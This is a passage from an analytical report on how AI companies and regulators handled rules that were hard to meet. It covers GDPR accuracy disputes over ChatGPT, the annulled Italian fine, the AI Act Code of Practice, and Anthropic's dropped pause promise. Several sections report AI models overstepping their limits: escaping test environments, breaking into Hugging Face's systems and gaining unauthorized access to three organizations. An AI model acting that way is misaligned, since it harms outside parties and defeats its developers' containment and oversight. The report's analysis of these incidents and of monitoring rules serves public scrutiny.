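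Participants are also unlikely to be typical. Ahlawat and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, personal contacts and online technology ethics groups, so they probably reached people who care more about the subject than most of their colleagues. Samples can be very small, too. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey about checking requirements under the AI Act, had ten participants, only five of them from industry. A study of that size can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is.

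Researchers promise anonymity so that employees can speak freely, but this makes the employees' accounts hard to check. Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately did not disclose which participants worked for which company, so readers cannot compare what an employee said with what their employer published, or find out whether a team wrote an impressive document after the launch.

Timing is another weakness. The interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* took place a year before the AI Act entered into force, and the search for the 161 studies ended in the month when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The research therefore shows almost nothing about how staff responded to those duties. The rules for high-risk systems do not start to apply until December 2027, so researchers could still interview the same engineers before and after that date, along with engineers whose products fall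 outside the rules, and ask both groups for examples of delayed or changed releases.

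## What regulators, courts and companies did when a rule could not be met

The engineers spoke anonymously when they told researchers that they could not reliably carry out deletion requests. OpenAI has had to explain a similar difficulty to regulators, in one case involving a date of birth.

### False statements about people

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's birthday wrong. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that Schrems confirmed he was the public figure. Under the GDPR, people can require a company to correct inaccurate data about them. OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date. It could block requests that mentioned Schrems, but according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, this would have meant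 blocking everything else about him.

CPO Magazine pointed out that OpenAI's privacy policy invited people to request corrections, but the policy warned that "technical complexities" might prevent them. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, replied that technology has to follow the law, not the other way around.

OpenAI was right that nobody could make ChatGPT correct about every birthday, but the GDPR's "every reasonable step" could have included training it not to give dates it was likely to get wrong. Blocking was also a crude remedy. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as having been jailed for bribery. The filter protected the mayor, but it also stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone else called Brian Hood.

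In March 2025 noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* notes that the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT, it stopped repeating the story. Noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model, and no outsider can check whether it is.

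Europe's data protection authorities formed a joint taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, partly because companies have to consider data protection when they design a system. It welcomed OpenAI's warnings that answers might be wrong, but found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

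The taskforce was less definite about what would be sufficient. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce's observation that OpenAI steered people from correction to erasure when correction was not feasible. Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* says the authorities asked OpenAI to keep improving the ways people could exercise their rights. The taskforce's views were preliminary, and it could not issue orders.

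### Italy's conditions, its fine and its defeat in court

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had dealt with the same problem a year earlier. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* sets out the conditions for lifting Italy's ban on the service. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, ask users to declare that they were adults, and let people, including non-users, object to the use of their data. It also had to let people correct false output about them, or have the data erased "if rectification was found to be technically unfeasible". ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

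The GDPR's right to correction has no exception for technical difficulty, so the Garante in effect created one by accepting erasure instead. But erasure is no easier than correction if it means removing a person from the model, because the only sure method is to retrain. In practice, OpenAI could offer a filter in place of erasure.

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) lists the alleged breaches:

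- OpenAI had not reported the data breach to the Garante.
- It had no legal basis for training on personal data.
- Its privacy notice was inadequate.
- It had no system for verifying users' ages.
- It had not run a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

The Garante fined OpenAI largely for neglecting duties that any company could have carried out, such as reporting a breach and paying for a publicity campaign. The fine also concerned the legal basis for training, which is a more difficult question. Inaccurate output was not among the grounds.

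On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to fine OpenAI €15 million. The court did not consider any of the alleged violations. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, and Ireland's authority recognized it as OpenAI's European base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that recognition. The court held that a case must move to the new authority unless the old one has already issued its final decision. Other national authorities had already passed their files to Ireland.

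The Irish authority can now take up the questions that the court left open. A February 2026 update to BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT* (2024) described national investigations into the accuracy of ChatGPT's output, among other things, as still under way. More than three years after the Italian ban, no European authority appears to have decided whether blocking a name satisfies the duty of accuracy. People who complain can get a filter, a notice or an objection form, and regulators have let these substitutes continue without ruling on whether they are enough. Edelman's judges at least stated that they accepted companies' structures as compliance.

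Legislators may settle part of the matter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including a rule that would require developers to remove any sensitive data, such as health information, that they found in their AI models. If removal required disproportionate effort, they could instead prevent the model from using the data in its output. The rule would write OpenAI's kind of substitute into law for sensitive data, but would not cover false statements in general.

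### Signing the Code of Practice, or refusing

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models can choose a substitute in advance by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act's duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

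Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta did not claim that it was unable to comply, which would have been hard to believe because its competitors had signed. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. The refusal was open resistance in Oliver's sense, and it at least let outsiders know Meta's position.

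Signing the code does not guarantee that a company will keep its promises. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), signers agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. They have five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. In May 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about this. OpenAI could easily have complied, since filing a report requires no scientific breakthrough.

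OpenAI keeps two sets of safety rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers duties under European law, while its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The companies may want to promise more than the law requires without making every promise legally enforceable. Or they may write one document for regulators and run the company by the other. An inspector could find out by asking which document staff had consulted before a particular training run.

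### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

By early September 2026, the Commission's AI Office had used its new enforcement powers to ask selected developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) also describes separate copyright questions sent to more than 30 companies.

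Incidents that summer made these questions more urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models did not technically escape, because the company had given them internet access by mistake.

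OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who was more cautious, saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

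The Commission may not have jurisdiction, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that the incident falls outside the law because OpenAI's models were unreleased. Yew and colleagues listed the use of this exemption as a possible form of avoision, though here the research was genuine.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data on whether a system meets the rules. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, even though the break-in at Hugging Face happened in the real world.

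The Commission has two other arguments. It told Soares that duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. It also told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The second argument has some support in a recital in the Act, which says that purely internal use does not put a model on the market if people's rights are unaffected. It could be argued that this recital does not cover a model used to attack other organizations.

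Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption does cover escaped models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. Its drafters seem to have assumed that a model in a laboratory could not hurt anyone outside it.

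Lawyers also disagree about what the Commission could do if it won. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and can only impose fines. That seems too pessimistic, because under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. But those measures do little about a model that was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab raised with Soares the related problem that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another.

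The duties at issue here are technically possible to meet. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks, not to achieve perfect containment. A developer can also disconnect a test environment from the internet, although the tests may then be less realistic. Both companies answered the Commission's questions, so neither treated the exemption as a reason to refuse cooperation. If they later rely on it to avoid a fine, they will be choosing the narrowest reading of the law because it is useful to them, rather than because they were unable to comply with a broader one.

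### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies sometimes write demanding rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, to safeguards that the company would need before going further. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, committed Anthropic to pause whenever growth in its models "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

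The policy had some effect. Anthropic says it built better filters for chemical and biological content to meet its third level of safeguards, which it activated in May 2025 at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it resembles small-scale technology forcing, in that a defined standard pushed engineers to develop something they might otherwise have postponed.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

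- It could not tell whether its models had crossed some of the thresholds. They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models arrived before the results.
- Governments had become less interested in safety rules and more interested in competitiveness.
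- Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which called the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have made the higher levels easy to meet by defining them differently, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. American states had done something similar when they adjusted what counted as proficient. Anthropic instead divided its policy into measures it would take regardless of competitors and measures it recommended for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them, and to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

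Many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some thought that safety promises from any laboratory were now worthless. The most detailed outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, who were critical at first but became more favorable. They point out that the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. But this clause was in a footnote, many people believed the commitment to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

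Williams and Freund see a practical advantage in the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. They also argue that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow in practice.

The new policy is still weaker in several ways. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. It also replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one based on the higher. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it sets its own new goals, judges its own progress, and needs outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

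This change could be read as an honest repair or as a retreat. Anthropic's evidence of impossibility concerned only the safeguards, and a company can always keep a promise to build certain safeguards or stop, because it can stop. Anthropic's real objection was that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That may well be true, but it is an argument about the consequences of keeping the promise, and Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise.

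The change was therefore a retreat, although an unusually open one. Anthropic explained what it had removed and why before it reached the levels in question, so customers and governments could respond. They would have learned much less if it had kept the old wording while planning to use the footnote. Its later conduct also fits its stated reason. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Williams and Freund had argued in March that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for a collective solution, and the essay is a start, although it demands much less of Anthropic than a pause would.

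### OpenAI pauses some of its training

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" abilities during development as well as at release, and the company must halt development until it has them. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company did smaller tests.

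OpenAI also adopted a new procedure under which monitoring software has to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An auditor could test this by triggering an alarm without warning and timing the response.

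Besides pausing training, OpenAI temporarily stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or reach outside networks. It did this after the Hugging Face incident and reviewed those jobs one by one. In August, a substantial part of its computing work was still waiting for safety changes.

This is much better evidence of real effort than a policy document, since idle research time is expensive and competitors kept working. But the account is OpenAI's own, and the company also had selfish reasons to act, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits, a European fine or the loss of customers. OpenAI had also failed to report the RubyGems incident in May, so a good response to one duty is weak evidence of how a company treats the others.

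OpenAI stopped one stage of training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. This shows that a leading developer can briefly stop part of its training without waiting for its competitors to agree. It does not refute Anthropic's argument about competition, because the pause that Anthropic had promised under its old policy might have lasted much longer, perhaps years, while the company waited for safeguards that nobody knew how to build.

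### The responses compared

The table sorts the cases by response and asks whether the company could have met the original requirement.

| Response | Case | Could the company have complied? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice | Yes; competitors signed | The Act still binds Meta |
| Narrow the reading | Lawyers argued that the AI Act exempts models in testing | Largely, by isolating the tests | The Commission has not decided |
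| Substitute a nearby measure | OpenAI offered filters and erasure instead of correction | Not for every statement, but it could have taken more reasonable steps | No ruling on accuracy |
| Amend the rule | Anthropic removed its promise to pause | Yes, by stopping | The company publishes goals and risk reports instead |
| Comply at a cost | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Yes, and it did | The two-week pause is over; OpenAI has adopted new monitoring rules |

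Only the dispute over accuracy involved a duty that plainly could not be met if read literally. In that dispute, the company and at least one regulator settled on substitutes. In the other cases, the obstacle was cost, competition or disagreement about the law. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't suggest that companies resist or reinterpret rules mainly when compliance is impossible.

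These cases also became public for reasons that make them unrepresentative. Noyb is a campaign group and has good reason to choose striking examples, such as a father falsely accused of murder. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own changes and could choose how to explain them. Companies that quietly discard a doubtful dataset or ignore a rule get no press coverage. The RubyGems incident happened in May, but the missing report became public only after the news site Euractiv investigated. Similar lapses that no journalist has noticed would not appear in the table.
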